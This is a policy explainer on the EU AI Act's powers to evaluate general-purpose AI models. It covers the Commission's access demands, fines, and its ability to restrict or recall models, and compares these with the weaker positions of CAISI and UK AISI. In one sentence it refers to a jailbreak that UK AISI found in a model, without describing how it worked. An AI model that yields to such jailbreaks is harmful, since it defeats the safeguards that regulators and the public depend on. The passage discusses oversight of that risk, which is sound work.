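The European Union's AI Act gives regulators powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5. The European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

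Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer has complied with the Act, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access through an API or other technical means and ask for source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

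If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. It can impose the same fines if the developer does not comply. An EU evaluator who found a jailbreak like the one UK AISI found could therefore do more than report it and rely on the developer to fix it voluntarily.

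The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a launch, so a developer could still release a model with a known weakness and face action afterwards. The Commission must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Its evaluations could give regulators much more control over safeguards without the public learning much more about how well those safeguards work.
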